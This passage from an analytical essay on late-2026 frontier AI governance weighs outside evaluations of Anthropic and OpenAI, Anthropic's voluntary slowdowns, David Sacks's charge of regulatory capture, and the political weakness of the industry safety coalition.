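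The second assessment exposed a weakness of the arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This speedup was Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down. METR could state its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

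That reason is hard to dismiss, because if Anthropic has found a way to make research much faster, publishing the details would help its rivals speed up too. But readers must then trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, and METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government body with access to the full version could partly solve this problem.

The evidence that OpenAI kept its promise is weaker. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators, and that people doubted both the science and the evaluators' independence. In October, METR published a test of how OpenAI monitors its own agents, for which two researchers had deep access for three weeks. But they tested the system OpenAI used in July, before Altman made his promise. The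 test shows that OpenAI has given outsiders temporary access, which is less than the permanent team Amodei described.

Evaluators with full access can tell the public that a company is moving too fast, but Amodei doesn't describe them as having the power to stop it. The company would have to choose to slow down, or a government would have to force it to.

### Slowing down alone

Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

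These were real sacrifices for a company in a commercial race, so companies do sometimes act alone even when they have something to lose. But a single company's sacrifice may achieve very little. In the first invented example above, a 14-day wait would add just seven days to the 100 that the company needed.

Evaluators are useful even if only one company admits them, because the public learns something about that company. A speed limit is less useful when only one company follows it. If Anthropic waits and its rivals don't, the most dangerous model may come from one of them. The collective measures therefore matter most for Amodei's purpose, but they are also the ones that made little progress.

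### Regulatory capture

Sacks responded to the November proposals the day they appeared, calling them "regulatory capture" (companies shaping regulation to serve themselves). He argued that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small companies can't, and that the plan would fail completely for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

The argument about fixed costs holds for a law that covers companies of every size. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for a startup with $40 million. A law can exempt small companies, however. If it covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as the main duties in California's SB 53 do, the same cost would always be less than 4% of revenue. Amodei was proposing legislation for frontier AI, and the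 charge is much weaker if the law defines the frontier narrowly.

A law with a narrow definition would exempt smaller models. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The exemption would address Sacks's objection but leave out a danger that part of the safety coalition wants to address.

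The speed limits are harder to explain as an attempt to crush startups, since they would bind the companies with the strongest models. They could still protect those companies from competition with one another. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company that slows down alone may fall behind, but it can stay ahead if its rivals slow down too. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in a shared limit, although a company that sincerely feared disaster would also want one.

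The September accord, which Sacks prefers, doesn't solve the problem he describes, because it lets the largest companies choose their own auditors and judge their own progress. People who distrust those companies' influence over a future regulator have little reason to prefer having no regulator.

### Those who never joined

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all asked for limits again in November, so the core of the September coalition had not split. VandeHei and Allen don't mention a new appeal from Musk, but a few weeks of silence is poor evidence that he had changed his mind.

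Most critics of the November plan had never belonged to the coalition. Sacks supported voluntary audits and opposed binding ones. Sanders had wanted a pause before Amodei published anything. Zuckerberg had agreed to audits and board oversight, but not to slowing down. None of them broke a promise by refusing to support the plan.

The safety advocates who criticised Anthropic's draft bill came closer to a split, because they shared its aim but rejected its wording. The companies also showed signs of internal division. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones entirely, which Amodei had twice ruled out.

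The coalition's main problem in the autumn was that it had never included the people who could turn its requests into law. Trump and his advisers preferred self-regulation, and Congress had passed nothing. The lack of legislation also spared the coalition a harder test. Companies had been forced to take sides on SB 1047, but no bill had yet required Altman or Hassabis to accept or reject a 90-day wait.
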